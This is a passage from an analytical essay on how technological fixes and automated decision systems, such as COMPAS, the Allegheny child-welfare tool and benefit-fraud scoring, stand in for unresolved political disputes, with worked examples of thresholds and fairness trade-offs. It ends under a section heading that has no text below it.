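# Automation as a way around unresolved political conflicts

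## What is a technological fix?

A technological fix is a technical device that people use to solve or reduce a social problem without first changing anyone's attitudes or settling the underlying dispute. For example, a car that protects a drunk driver in a crash prevents injuries without stopping anyone from driving drunk. The American physicist Alvin Weinberg coined the phrase in 1965, and engineers, historians and policy scholars have since argued about which problems such devices can solve. Their debate is now relevant to automated systems that governments, schools and companies install where the public disagrees about how to police, who deserves benefits, what people may say online, or how to stop school shootings.

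### Origins in the Watts riots

Weinberg directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, which grew out of the wartime atomic bomb project. In August 1965 harsh police treatment of a Black motorist set off a week of unrest, arson and looting in Watts, a neighbourhood of Los Angeles. According to Johnston's *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (2018), Weinberg wrote to Donald Hornig, President Lyndon Johnson's assistant for science, two days after the unrest ended. He wondered whether a "cheap engineering fix" could make riots less likely long enough for deeper social changes to take hold. Riots seemed to come in the hottest weather, so he proposed air conditioners for slum dwellings, preferably with television as well. Four days later he sent the idea to John McCone, who chaired the California inquiry into the riots, with an estimate of $40 million for some 150,000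 dwellings, or about $270 each. No written reply from either man survives.

Weinberg admitted to Emmanuel Mesthene, who ran a Harvard programme on technology and society, that the proposal was superficial and "possibly heartless", but said it might work. He also asked Mesthene whether someone could find a cheap fix for every social problem, one that "short-cuts and makes irrelevant the issues of human conflict" underneath it.

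Engineers had told similar stories for decades. Howard Scott, who led the interwar Technocracy movement and wanted engineers to replace politicians, liked to tell one about streetcars. In Scott's story, retold in *The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All* (Johnston, 2018), passengers rode on the outside platforms and fell off, and laws, policing and public education did little to stop them until engineers built cars without platforms. Nobody wanted passengers to fall, whereas in Watts people disagreed about how the police behaved and what Black residents were owed.

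### Weinberg's argument

Weinberg made the idea public in two speeches in 1966, the second of which became the essay *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (Weinberg, 1966). The essay uses "social engineering" for any attempt to change people's motives, whether by law, education, moral appeal or organisation. Weinberg argued that a social problem exists because many people individually behave in a way that society finds unacceptable, so solving it means persuading many people to do things such as have fewer babies or drive more carefully. Solving a technical problem takes far fewer decisions. For example, setting up the Manhattan Project was relatively simple once President Roosevelt had decided to pursue atomic energy.

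Persuasion is slow, especially when people feel threatened by the change. Weinberg's example was the reluctance of poor white Americans to accept Black Americans as equals. By contrast, engineers who understand the science behind a rocket or a reactor can judge fairly easily whether it will work. So it made sense to ask how far people could get around social problems by reducing them to technical ones. A fix might eliminate the problem without changing attitudes, or it might change the problem enough to make a solution more feasible. The second claim is much weaker, and Weinberg moved between the two.

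Weinberg's first premise, that a social problem consists of individuals behaving unacceptably, assumes that society already agrees on what is acceptable. This assumption holds for drunk driving but fails where people disagree about whose behaviour is at fault, or whether anyone's is. Weinberg did notice that social problems are hard to define precisely, since nobody can say exactly when a city counts as renewed or the air as clean enough, but he did not conclude that this limits the technological fix.

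His own examples differ a good deal in how much political conflict they involve:

- **Safer cars** involve the least. Weinberg took the example from the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, who held that redesigning cars would cut deaths faster than teaching people to drive carefully. Wunsch, reviewing a later book by Johnston, puts American road deaths per mile driven at 7% of the 1923 rate, and credits safety glass, seat belts, air bags and better highways. Legislators still had to require belts and set speed limits, he adds, and someone had to convince the public. People fought over the means and the cost, while hardly anyone disputed that fewer deaths would be better.
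- **The intrauterine device** replaced the daily resolve that the pill demands with a single decision. Weinberg treated birth control mainly as a problem of motivation, and conceded that the device solved only part of it where a man's standing depended on how many children he had. He said little about moral objections to contraception, or about who should decide how many children Indian women have.
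- **Desalination** addressed a real conflict over shares. Southern California took water from Northern California, and New York City from upstate. One camp wanted people to use less; Weinberg asked what right anyone had to deny Americans their green lawns and swimming pools. Water from the sea "deprives no one of his share", so enough of it at a low enough price would remove the reason to fight. That is a genuine way for a device to end a conflict, but it depends on the price. Weinberg expected nuclear plants to produce fresh water for less than ten cents per thousand gallons. The Johnson administration did not pursue the grand scheme of nuclear-powered farming and industry that he later built on this hope.
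- **The hydrogen bomb** left the quarrel between the superpowers where it was and made acting on it suicidal. Weinberg thought it the nearest thing yet to a quick fix for war.
- **Air conditioners for Watts** are the plainest case of a fix aimed at a political conflict. Even if heat does make riots more likely, a cooler flat changes nothing about police conduct, discrimination or poverty. In the essay Weinberg listed the idea among the "really fanciful" ones. He nonetheless went on to lobby the Johnson administration for air-conditioned low-income housing, as Johnston found.

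### What Weinberg conceded

Critics of the technological fix often repeat objections that Weinberg had already made. Technical solutions to social problems, he wrote, "tend to be incomplete and metastable, to replace one social problem with another". In physics, a metastable state is one that lasts until a strong enough disturbance ends it. The peace maintained by the hydrogen bomb was metastable in the short term because whoever struck first still had a large advantage, and in the long term because the gap between rich and poor nations would eventually need resolving.

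His remedy for both was more technology. Civil defence would reduce the attacker's advantage, and desalting plants, at about $4 billion a year, could feed more than ten million additional people annually. This arguably fits his critics' worry that each fix requires another.

But he granted that the social engineers were right that fixes are at best temporary, create new problems, and require social action to put into effect. "Technology will never replace social engineering," he concluded, answering no to the question in his title. His example of what society must eventually turn to was the Supreme Court's ruling on desegregation. In that ruling, a body with the authority to decide a bitterly contested question did so openly, which no device could have done. He thought a fix could widen the options and give society more time, so that change could come gradually instead of through violence.

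The phrase "technological fix" spread more widely than these concessions. Weinberg promoted the essay hard, and seven periodicals printed it within about a year, from a journal of behavioural science to a magazine on air power and space. He also proposed to the Defense Department a wall between North and South Vietnam, then backed away from the idea as "very amateurish". Johnston attributes part of the concept's success to its vagueness, which let Weinberg present a fix as a stopgap to one audience and as a replacement for social science to another.

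The sociologists Eugene Burns and Kenneth Studer made the most useful early criticism in a mid-1970s exchange with Weinberg, which Johnston quotes. They wrote that safer cars and polio vaccine make sense as fixes because they "complement many traditional social values", but doubted that poverty was nearly as tractable. Weinberg replied that social fixes also have unforeseen side effects and have historically gone wrong more badly. He may have been right, but this does not answer their criticism, which was about why some technological fixes work and others do not.

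### When a fix can work

Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy, and the economist Richard Nelson offered an answer in the journal *Nature* in December 2008. They compared two goals that almost everyone shares, preventing disease and teaching children to read. Vaccination has made enormous progress. Reading instruction has absorbed a great deal of research with much less to show for it. Arizona State University's *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* summarises the three rules they drew from the contrast:

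1. **The technology must carry most of the cause and effect that links the problem to its solution.** A vaccine deals with nearly all the variables that matter for preventing the disease, so it works reliably even in a badly run health system. Where knowledge has to pass through training, incentives and organisations, as in a classroom, improvement is much harder.
2. **People must be able to judge the effects by relatively unambiguous or uncontroversial criteria.** Parents, doctors, school districts and insurers can all see whether a vaccine prevents disease, and they can coordinate on that basis. No method of teaching reading has won lasting dominance, and Sarewitz and Nelson found no compelling evidence of improved results even over a century.
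3. **Research helps most when it improves a standardised technical core that already exists.** Vaccination has had such a core for more than two hundred years, and the teaching of reading has none.

The Sarewitz-Nelson rules are rules of thumb. In *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules*, Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz argue that the rules are neither necessary nor sufficient for technical progress. Alessandro Volta, for example, invented the electric battery with no body of theory behind him and no standard design to improve. The paper recommends using the rules to identify routes unlikely to solve a given problem.

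Pielke's *The Covid Vaccine and Learning to Love the Technological Fix* quotes Sarewitz and Nelson's remark in *Nature* that a successful fix lets people keep "the diversity of values and interests" that blocks other routes. This is consistent with the agreement the second rule requires, because people can want the same result for different reasons. A parent may care about one child and an insurer about its costs, but both accept the number of measles cases as the measure. Even people who object to vaccines on moral grounds count the cases the same way.

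Contraception is an example without that overlap. Pielke notes that some people see it as a solution to unwanted pregnancy and others as a licence for immoral behaviour. Even when it works as designed, the two groups will still disagree about whether it has made things better.

Sarewitz himself later warned against generalising from vaccines. In *The Vaccine Exception*, published in Issues in Science and Technology in 2021, he called them "an exception, not an exemplar" and contrasted them with the other measures against COVID-19. Whether six feet is the "correct" distance between strangers depends partly on how the virus spreads and partly on how much risk people will accept to keep some of their ordinary life. Experts can choose a number, but it is a judgement rather than a precise measurement.

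### Wicked problems and solutionism

*Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), by Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, calls a policy problem "wicked" when people's values conflict, so they can't agree on how to define it or what would count as solving it. The paper contrasts wicked problems with "tame" ones such as a chess puzzle, where everyone can tell when the player has solved it. Poverty is a wicked problem because people who blame the regional economy define it differently from people who blame a lack of skills, and each definition implies a different remedy.

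In *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013), the writer Evgeny Morozov popularised "solutionism" as a pejorative term for the habit of recasting complex social questions as neatly defined problems with computable answers. He argues that solutionists not only apply fixes to wicked problems but also often presume a problem where a closer look would find none. In his view, some of the inefficiency and ambiguity in politics may be worth keeping. He does not advocate inaction, and he accepts that many of the issues solutionists take up, including climate change, are urgent.

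Solutionism is more ambitious than Weinberg's programme. Weinberg wanted to spare people the disruption of social change, while solutionism, as Pajot describes it in *Le solutionnisme technologique* (2025), aims to transform society, with private companies in the lead. Pajot also finds it in the security and health policies of Western states. He argues that solutionists tend to start with a solution and then look for a matching problem. Weinberg had seen something similar in 1966 and rather approved. He doubted that Americans would have worried so much about running out of energy if nuclear power had not offered an answer.

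A technical answer to a social problem is not always a mistake. *LLMs in the Real World* (2026), a paper on the use of language models in emergencies, criticises solutionism but grants that technology often helps, provided the social context supports it.

### Why political conflicts fail the second rule

Of the three rules, the one about an agreed measure of success matters most for political conflicts. Research can sometimes help meet the other two, since engineers may find the missing causal link or turn a craft into a standard procedure that others can improve. But more research will not produce an agreed measure of success where people want different outcomes.

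Suppose Los Angeles had bought the air conditioners. An official who wanted calm would have counted riots the following summer, while a resident who wanted fair treatment would have counted stops, beatings and complaints against the police. The programme could have prevented every riot without reducing any of these. An engineer could not have settled which measure was right, because that was a large part of what the two sides disagreed about.

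Automated systems make disagreement about goals hard to avoid, because their designers have to state the goal explicitly. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) makes this point about the objective function, the quantity that a designer sets an AI system to maximise or minimise. People seldom agree on what "better" means in social matters, so finding a proper objective first requires political negotiation. Expecting the system to produce that agreement is circular, because nobody can meaningfully apply the system until the agreement exists. Even a goal that everyone endorses may not be enough. Nearly everyone wants pupils to learn more, but using software that tracks their behaviour and friendships to achieve this reopens disputes about privacy and the role of teachers.

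People can build the system without an agreement. An agency can choose a measure itself or accept the one a vendor has built in, and the system will run on it whether or not the public would have chosen the same one.

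## How does a political dispute become a technical setting?

Many automated systems use measures that nobody disputes, or that a legislature adopted after proper debate. Whether a system has replaced a political decision depends on what the people with authority had already decided when they installed it.

### Carrying out, informing and standing in

Software that checks benefit claims against published eligibility rules applies, the same way every time, rules that people have already debated and adopted. But some rules may be too vague to program. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, warns that programmers may fill such gaps with their own judgement, which amounts to making policy without the authority to do so.

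A forecast can inform a decision without settling it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, one model predicted high infection rates in prisons and overloaded hospitals. According to *False Positivism*, a Real Life essay on government by data, officials released some prisoners early because of the forecast, while other people cited it in favour of more surveillance technology inside prisons. Both sides still had to make their case.

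An automated system takes the place of a political decision when it applies one answer to an ongoing dispute that the body with authority has not openly decided. For example, a fraud score that sends claimants to investigators does this if nobody has decided how many honest people may come under suspicion for each dishonest one caught.

The textbook chapter sorts automation differently, by where the rule comes from. People may write the rule by hand, or a computer may derive it, either by imitating past human judgements or by finding which features predict some outcome. Prediction is probably best suited to replacing a decision. A committee that writes rules has to argue about each criterion and its weight, whereas a team that builds a predictive system argues mostly about the target and gets the weights from the data. But a hand-written rule can also replace a decision, if its programmer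 settled a point that the legislature had left open.

The following working test for standing in is this reference's own and has no standing in the literature. All four conditions must hold:

1. People disagree about ends, rights or burdens, and not only about the best means to an agreed end.
2. A body with the authority to decide the matter, such as a legislature, a court or a school board, has not openly done so.
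3. The system embeds one answer, so that running it means acting on that answer.
4. Adopting the system makes an open decision seem unnecessary.

Wisconsin's use of COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, comes close to meeting all four. A defendant named Loomis challenged its use in his sentencing, and one issue was how far such a program may take gender into account. The US Solicitor General, who represents the federal government before the Supreme Court, conceded in 2017 that this was "a serious constitutional question". The state said that COMPAS compared each offender with a "norming" group of the same gender. Mulligan and Bamberger (2019) write in *Procurement as Policy* that the courts never managed to determine how the program used gender. They found no record that Wisconsin had deliberated about it, and concluded that the state had left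 the choice to the vendor. Meanwhile, sentencing continued. The Solicitor General cited the uncertainty about how COMPAS handled gender as a reason for the Supreme Court not to take the case, and the Court declined it.

The second condition fits least well, because Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to use the scores, with written warnings about their limits. The court ruled without establishing what the program did with gender.

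The fourth condition is the hardest to prove, because it concerns a debate that did not happen. Some systems meet the first three conditions and then provoke that debate. The test does not measure harm. If a legislature openly votes for a harsh threshold, a system that applies it carries out a settled decision, however bad the decision is.

### Where values enter

The builders of a predictive system have to choose a target, the outcome it will predict. They usually cannot observe the thing they care about, so they settle for a proxy. Police departments want to predict crime, but they have data on arrests, and many crimes never lead to an arrest. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* points out that even a perfect forecast of crime would not show how to reduce it. Sending more officers to the predicted places might simply produce more arrests there.

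In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, officials who receive a report of child maltreatment consult the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The tool estimates the likelihood that a child will enter foster care within two years, according to *AI Mismatches* (2025), though people often describe it as predicting harm to children. Officials and courts decide which children enter foster care, so this outcome partly reflects how the authorities have treated similar families. Someone who thinks the authorities remove too many children from poor homes will object to the choice of outcome, however accurately the tool predicts it.

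A proxy that seems poor may be a mistake, or it may reflect what the institution wanted. The textbook chapter discusses a healthcare system that used predicted costs to choose patients for extra care. Black patients cost less than equally sick patients of other races, partly because they received less care, so the algorithm underestimated their need. Most accounts treat cost as a badly chosen proxy for health. The chapter adds that the healthcare system may have wanted to cut costs. If so, the proxy suited its purpose, and the dispute is about the goal.

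Training data carry assumptions about whose behaviour counts as normal. In 2002 the US Department of Agriculture barred several grocery shops from accepting food stamps because its monitoring system had found suspicious card payments, including large purchases minutes apart and sums in whole dollars. The shops served mainly Muslim East African customers. Mulligan and Bamberger recount that a reporter found ordinary explanations for the payments. Women without cars shopped together in twos and threes, ordered halal meat by the dollar instead of by the pound, and sometimes spent $150 on a whole goat to freeze. A single model for all shoppers made these habits look like fraud. Whether to build separate models for different communities is a policy question, because it means deciding whether the state should treat them differently.

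Not every design choice in machine learning is political. The philosopher Sterkenburg (2025) is unsatisfied by the blanket claim that machine learning is value-laden throughout, because textbooks give apparently factual reasons for many design choices. A decision tree, for example, sorts cases by splitting them repeatedly, and engineers can choose among several formulas for picking the splits. Elkan (2001) explains in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that these formulas behave much alike. A voter probably wouldn't care which formula an agency uses, but might care a great deal about what the agency chooses to predict, or how high a score must be before an investigator calls.

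### The threshold

A risk score is only an estimate, so someone has to decide when it is high enough to act on. Suppose a claimant has probability *p* of having committed fraud. Let *B* be the harm of missing a fraud and *C* the harm of wrongly flagging an honest person, each measured against what the right decision would have cost. If the agency leaves the claimant alone, the expected harm is *pB*. If it flags the claimant, the expected harm is (1 − *p*)*C*. Flagging does less harm on average when

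*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*

Adding *pC* to both sides gives *p*(*B* + *C*) > *C*, so the agency should flag when

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

Elkan derived the general version of this rule, and *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) states it in this form. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the harms. It is 0.5 if a miss and a wrong flag are equally bad, and 0.1 if a miss is nine times as bad.

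Suppose an agency scores 100,000 claimants and its estimates are exactly right:

| Chance of fraud | Claimants | Dishonest | Honest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 2,000 | 1,200 | 800 |
| 20% | 8,000 | 1,600 | 6,400 |
| 1% | 90,000 | 900 | 89,100 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the system flags only the top row, which includes 800 innocent people, and misses 2,500 frauds. At 0.1, it also flags the middle row, which raises the number of innocent people flagged to 7,200 and reduces the number of missed frauds to 900. The model and the data are the same in both cases, and only the ranking of the two harms has changed.

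Lowering the threshold catches another 1,600 frauds and flags another 6,400 honest people, or four for each additional fraud caught. The lower setting makes sense only to someone who thinks a missed fraud is more than four times as bad as a wrong flag. People who disagree about that could not settle it with more data on claimants.

*Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* traces doctors' use of treatment thresholds to Pauker and Kassirer, who published the idea in 1975. *The threshold model revisited* defines the threshold as the probability of disease at which treating and not treating seem equally good. Usually the same patient suffers from either mistake, and the doctor can ask what that patient prefers. With benefit fraud, a wrong flag hurts an honest claimant and a miss costs the taxpayer, so the threshold determines how the harm from mistakes is split between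 people with opposed interests.

Attempts to measure the ratio have not settled it. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates that in criminal justice a miss is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm. Those figures imply thresholds of about 28% and 6%, and the 8,000 people in the middle row of the example above fall between them. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson got a very different answer by asking people whether they would rather be the victim of a given crime or spend a given time in jail. People minded jail so much that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify detention, and Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing tool could identify anyone that dangerous.

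In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) describes their survey as a rare attempt to face the question. He says most studies avoid it, sometimes by treating the budget as fixed. If the agency in the example has enough investigators for 2,000 cases, it will flag the 2,000 highest scores, and nobody will seem to have ranked the harms, even though someone chose to pay for that many investigators. An agency can also avoid the question by accepting a default. Elkan notes that standard learning methods, which aim for the most correct answers overall, in effect set the threshold at 0.5. Leaving it there treats a wrong flag and a miss as equally bad.

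Better prediction does help. Narayanan quotes a simulation in which replacing judges' predictions with an algorithm's could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. People on both sides of the argument might welcome either result, but they would still have to choose how much to reduce crime and how much to reduce jailing.

### Two meanings of fair

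A threshold determines how many mistakes of each kind the system makes, but not who suffers them. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS had rated Black defendants who did not reoffend as high risk nearly twice as often as their white counterparts. Northpointe, which made the program, replied that a high rating meant the same chance of reoffending for both groups, and the figures behind both claims were correct.

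A small example shows how this can happen. Take two groups of 1,000 people, in which 40% of group A and 20% of group B have done whatever the system is looking for. A "high" score means a 60% chance of guilt in both groups, and a "low" score means 10%. Only one division of each group fits these figures:

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High score | 360 guilty, 240 innocent | 120 guilty, 80 innocent |
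| Low score | 40 guilty, 360 innocent | 80 guilty, 720 innocent |
| Innocent people flagged | 240 of 600 (40%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| Guilty people missed | 40 of 400 (10%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |

The score means the same thing for everyone, but an innocent person in group A is four times as likely to come under suspicion. Someone who judges the system by what an investigator can learn from a high score will call it fair, but an innocent member of group A has good reason to disagree.

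Chouldechova showed that this conflict follows from arithmetic. Let *p* now stand for a group's base rate and PPV for the share of flagged people who are guilty. FPR is the share of innocent people whom the system flags, and FNR is the share of guilty people whom it misses. For any group,

FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If a flag is equally reliable in two groups but their base rates differ, the system cannot have equal rates of both false positives and false negatives across the groups. Chouldechova's data covered 6,150 Black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida. Within two years, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended. Some critics thought ProPublica had counted people as high risk at too low a score, but the imbalance in error rates remained when Chouldechova raised the cut-off from 4 to 7 on the ten-point scale.

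Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about the scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold. They considered three conditions:

- Among people with a given score, the share who turn out positive matches that score in each group.
- People who turn out negative have the same average score in both groups.
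- People who turn out positive have the same average score in both groups.

All three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. In the example, innocent people average a score of 30% in group A and 15% in group B. Even satisfying the conditions approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The theorem applies however people arrive at the scores, so a panel of judges estimating risk by hand would face the same conflict.

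An agency can equalise one measure by giving up another. Suppose it ignored three-quarters of the high scores in group A, chosen at random. It would then flag 10% of innocent people in each group, and a flagged person would still have a 60% chance of being guilty. But it would miss 310 of the 400 guilty people in group A, or nearly 78%, compared with 40% in group B.

The base rates are open to dispute as well. Nobody can observe every crime a released defendant commits, so the developers of such tools count new arrests instead. Mulligan and Bamberger point out that arrests also depend on where the police patrol, and that police have historically patrolled communities of color more heavily. If so, part of the gap between 51% and 39% may come from differences in policing. The arithmetic is the same either way, but people who disagree about the police will disagree about what the gap means.

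Narayanan, who co-wrote the textbook on fairness in machine learning, now thinks the debate has distracted from more important questions. He asks whether COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. Someone who objects to jailing people for crimes they have not yet committed would still object. He also calls fairness metrics "a back door for values" because they let advocates recast partisan questions about redistribution as technical ones. How much disparity is acceptable is still a political question. On this view, an agency could adjust its error rates to satisfy an auditor without anyone deciding whether it should score people at all.

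### Whether design exposes the dispute

Hatipoğlu argues in *Wicked problems are not algorithmic puzzles* (2026) that using an algorithm on a politically contested problem moves the politics into the algorithm's design rather than removing it. Governments have to weigh catching fraud against the dignity of claimants, and data cannot settle how they should do so. But an algorithm needs targets, thresholds and proxies, so someone ranks these values while building it. The ranking then reaches the citizen as a score or a flag, which looks like a technical result. He says publishing the code would not solve this, because explaining how a model works does not show whether the state should use it for that purpose. He would let governments keep using algorithms, which can help officials find cases that need attention, but would limit their role more strictly the more a decision depends on competing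 values.

The threshold example supports his claim that technical choices contain political judgements, but it is less certain that this makes the judgements harder to see. A caseworker who goes by instinct also ranks the harms, and nobody can look up that ranking. An agency that flags at 20% is acting as if a missed fraud were four times as bad as a wrong flag, and anyone who learns the threshold can work this out.

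In *Algorithms for the People* (2023), the political theorist Josh Simons builds a more hopeful argument on that difference. He argues that machine learning forces institutions to make deliberate choices about how they decide, and so it often "surfaces disagreements about previously implicit or ignored values, goals, and priorities". A study of American housing assistance, described in the textbook chapter, shows what he hopes to change. Housing authorities ranked veterans above households with especially heavy rents, and seldom said why. Having to name a target for a model to predict would have forced them to say whom the programme was for. Simons also sees the danger that Hatipoğlu describes. He warns that designers have to state their reasoning in numbers, and that a "veil of scientific authority" covers the judgements behind it.

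The philosopher Lily Hu, who reviewed the book in Boston Review (2024), agrees that design choices are political and that algorithms make it easier to audit a system. But she thinks Simons makes machine learning look like a special threat, when decisions about child welfare always had high stakes. Her main example is the Allegheny tool, which makes investigation the default for scores above one threshold and no investigation the default for scores below another. The county records and reviews any caseworker who overrides the result. Simons imagines the tool displacing an empathetic caseworker who knows the history of racism in American welfare. Hu replies that many poor families have met a very different kind of caseworker, and cites the scholar Dorothy Roberts, who calls the child welfare system "benevolent terror". Keeping the old system is therefore as political a choice as buying a new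 one. Hu adds that debating values is not enough, because people also need the power to act on their conclusions.

Hu is right that human discretion is not a neutral baseline, but there is reason to doubt that writing values down will lead to a real argument about them. Narayanan draws this reason from the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who observed in 1959 that administrators rarely agree on values before choosing a policy. They compare actual policies and settle on one they can all accept, often without agreeing why. So officials have no principled way to supply the explicit goals an algorithm needs. The most persistent party may get its way, or officials may leave the choice of goals to engineers, who choose whatever is easiest to build.

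The public can debate a setting only if it knows about it, and American agencies often do not know the settings of their own systems. Mulligan and Bamberger report that agencies usually have no say over a purchased system's thresholds or its balance between false positives and false negatives. They cite a study in which researchers requested records about six algorithmic programs from 42 agencies in 23 states. Only one jurisdiction could supply both the algorithm and substantial detail about how it was developed, and most had no record of what problem the model was meant to solve. Federal law also exempts contracts and internal management from the public procedures that apply to new policy. The Internal Revenue Service, for example, has called its predictive modelling "internal enforcement policy" that needs no public comment during development.

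Allegheny County was the only jurisdiction that could answer, so its tool should be a favourable case for Simons. The county commissioned an outside ethical review and held six public meetings about the project. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) reviewed the official documents and found that the external stakeholders in the county's own evaluation were staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge, but not the parents whom the tool would score. At the public meetings, people discussed whether the tool would collect new data about families, and the presenters explained that it used only data the county already had. The paper calls the case "foreclosure at procurement".

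## Why do institutions automate instead of deciding?

Officials may buy an automated system before the people it scores have had a say because they want to avoid an argument with them, or because they have too many cases and too few staff. Both reasons can apply to the same purchase. Much of the theory about officials' motives is based on rules, agencies and statistics that are older than today's software.

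### Avoiding blame

Politicians care more about escaping blame for unpopular actions than about winning credit for popular ones, as the political scientist Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986). He reasoned that voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains, so a benefit cut loses more votes than an equal increase wins. Politicians therefore keep awkward issues off the agenda, find scapegoats or pass the decision to someone else. They may even give up discretion that would let them claim credit. In 1972, for example, the US Congress tied future Social Security pensions to prices, so its members gave up some chances to vote for a popular increase in return for having to refuse one less often.

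Christopher Hood, who studies public administration, sorted ways of avoiding blame into three groups in *The Blame Game* (2011). Officials can manage what the public hears, put someone else formally in charge, or choose procedures that leave little to anyone's judgement. Buying an automated system can do the last two at once, because a vendor supplies the judgement and staff follow the system's score. Hood also described "herding", in which officials do what everyone else does. A county that buys the same program as its neighbours will not face the blame alone if the program fails.

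Judges might follow risk scores to protect themselves from blame, according to the legal scholar Harry Surden. If a judge releases a defendant with a high risk score who then commits a crime, critics can point to the score the judge ignored. Following the score is safer because the judge can cite it in defence. The economist Alex Albright found behaviour consistent with this in Kentucky, where a lenient recommendation made a lenient bail decision about 50% more likely in borderline cases. She suggests that judges expect less blame for a release that goes wrong if the recommendation supported it. But judges might also behave this way because they trust the recommendation.

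A legislature or agency can use automation to avoid blame for a whole policy, as Surden's judge does for a single case. If a benefits agency announced that it would investigate anyone with a 20% chance of fraud, it would be telling the public that up to four in five people with that score were honest. If the agency lets a vendor set the threshold, opponents have no vote or speech to attack.

### Numbers as protection

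In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that officials adopt strict numerical rules when powerful outsiders distrust their judgement. Quantification, he wrote, is "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide." His main contrast is between French state engineers and the US Army Corps of Engineers. The French engineers had elite training and a secure position, so they could calculate a great deal and still use their discretion. The Corps had to defend its dams against railways, power companies and rival federal agencies, and under that pressure it turned cost-benefit analysis into an increasingly uniform set of rules.

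His account fits police forces and welfare agencies well, since critics often accuse their staff of prejudice or favouritism. It's also more favourable to officials than Weaver's, because the public may have good reasons to want officials to be bound by rules, and an official who accepts such rules isn't necessarily hiding anything.

A recent example is Albania's "AI minister", Diella, which AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI chatbots influence governments* describes as designed to handle public procurement. Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a way to keep corruption out of tenders. Handing tenders to a machine may appeal to people who think officials take bribes. But someone still has to decide how much weight to give price, quality and local jobs, and an honest official would face the same choice.

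### Depoliticisation, with and without intent

Depoliticisation means moving a choice out of open political argument and into a technical or administrative process. In 2006, the political scientists Matthew Flinders and Jim Buller distinguished three ways politicians attempt this. Politicians can hand the choice to a separate body, bind themselves to a rule, or persuade voters that no real choice exists. Flinders and Buller thought the term slightly misleading, because the politics continues somewhere less visible.

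Officials can have a vendor or agency run an automated system, apply a fixed threshold, and describe the result as what the data show. In *Public policymaking*, an opinion essay for the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, MacQuillan argues that calling a policy "data-driven" implies some objectivity, especially on contentious matters such as rationing public services.

Institutions can also delegate after openly making a political decision. When the British government gave the Bank of England control of interest rates in 1997, ministers kept the power to set the inflation target. A legislature could similarly debate how many honest people an agency may investigate for fraud, then have the agency use scoring software to find the cases.

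Flinders and Buller wrote about deliberate tactics. *The Anti-Politics Machine* (1990), by the anthropologist James Ferguson, describes something less deliberate in a rural development project in Thaba-Tseka, in the mountains of Lesotho. The World Bank and the Canadian government began funding the project in 1975. Many families in the area depended on the wages of men who worked in South African mines, and their poverty had a great deal to do with lost land and South Africa's labour system. Planners instead described the area as an isolated farming economy that lacked roads, markets and modern methods.

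An aid agency could do little about those causes, but it could offer roads and better livestock. The project largely failed to transform farming. It did bring a road and government offices, which extended the state's reach into a region where it had many opponents. Ferguson argued that no one had planned this. The planners treated poverty as a technical problem because their institutions could act only on technical problems.

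Automation can therefore leave a dispute undecided whether or not officials intended to avoid the decision. They intend to avoid it if they know about the dispute and choose a system partly so that they won't have to rule on it. None of the four conditions for standing in for a decision concerns motive, but motive matters to anyone who wants to change the outcome. Officials who never noticed that a threshold involved a value judgement may be willing to debate it once someone tells them, while officials who were avoiding that debate will probably resist.

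### Vendors, grants and talk of certainty

Some institutions adopt an automated system because a funder offers money for it. In 2009 the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Justice Department, gave seven police departments grants to plan experiments with predictive policing. A police chief cannot spend such a grant on youth clubs, so the resulting purchase may reflect the funder's priorities more than the chief's view of how to police.

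In a crisis, officials also favour whatever is ready. Weinberg proposed air conditioners as a quick answer to the Watts riots, and after a school shooting a security company can deliver equipment sooner than a divided legislature can agree on gun law. An official who buys something may be acting quickly to avoid blame for doing nothing, without any wish to avoid the larger argument.

Public talk about AI adds to the pressure to automate. *Creating certainty where there is none* (Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat, 2025) analysed 31 texts by writers including computer scientists, company heads, investors and journalists, mostly from the year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Thirteen of the texts were enthusiastic about AI, ten expected catastrophe, five criticised both camps and three presented several views. Both the enthusiasts and the pessimists tended to describe the future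 as a single course that AI was already taking. The paper argues that this leaves citizens and governments to react urgently to a future that someone else has set, with little time to discuss whether they want it.

The certainty in the paper's title is about the future of AI itself. The texts it studies were written by commentators, so they cannot show that a welfare manager or police chief expects AI to settle a dispute. The paper also criticizes commentators for overstating how fast the technology would improve, but progress since then has undercut that criticism. Its political argument still stands, because even a correct forecast of what AI can do would not settle whether a government should use it to assess claimants.

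Vendors and commentators also describe AI systems as if the systems themselves made decisions. *AI Narrative Breakdown* argues that this diverts attention from the companies and authorities that program, buy and deploy them. An agency can benefit from this language even if it did not invent it.

### Caseloads, costs and imitation

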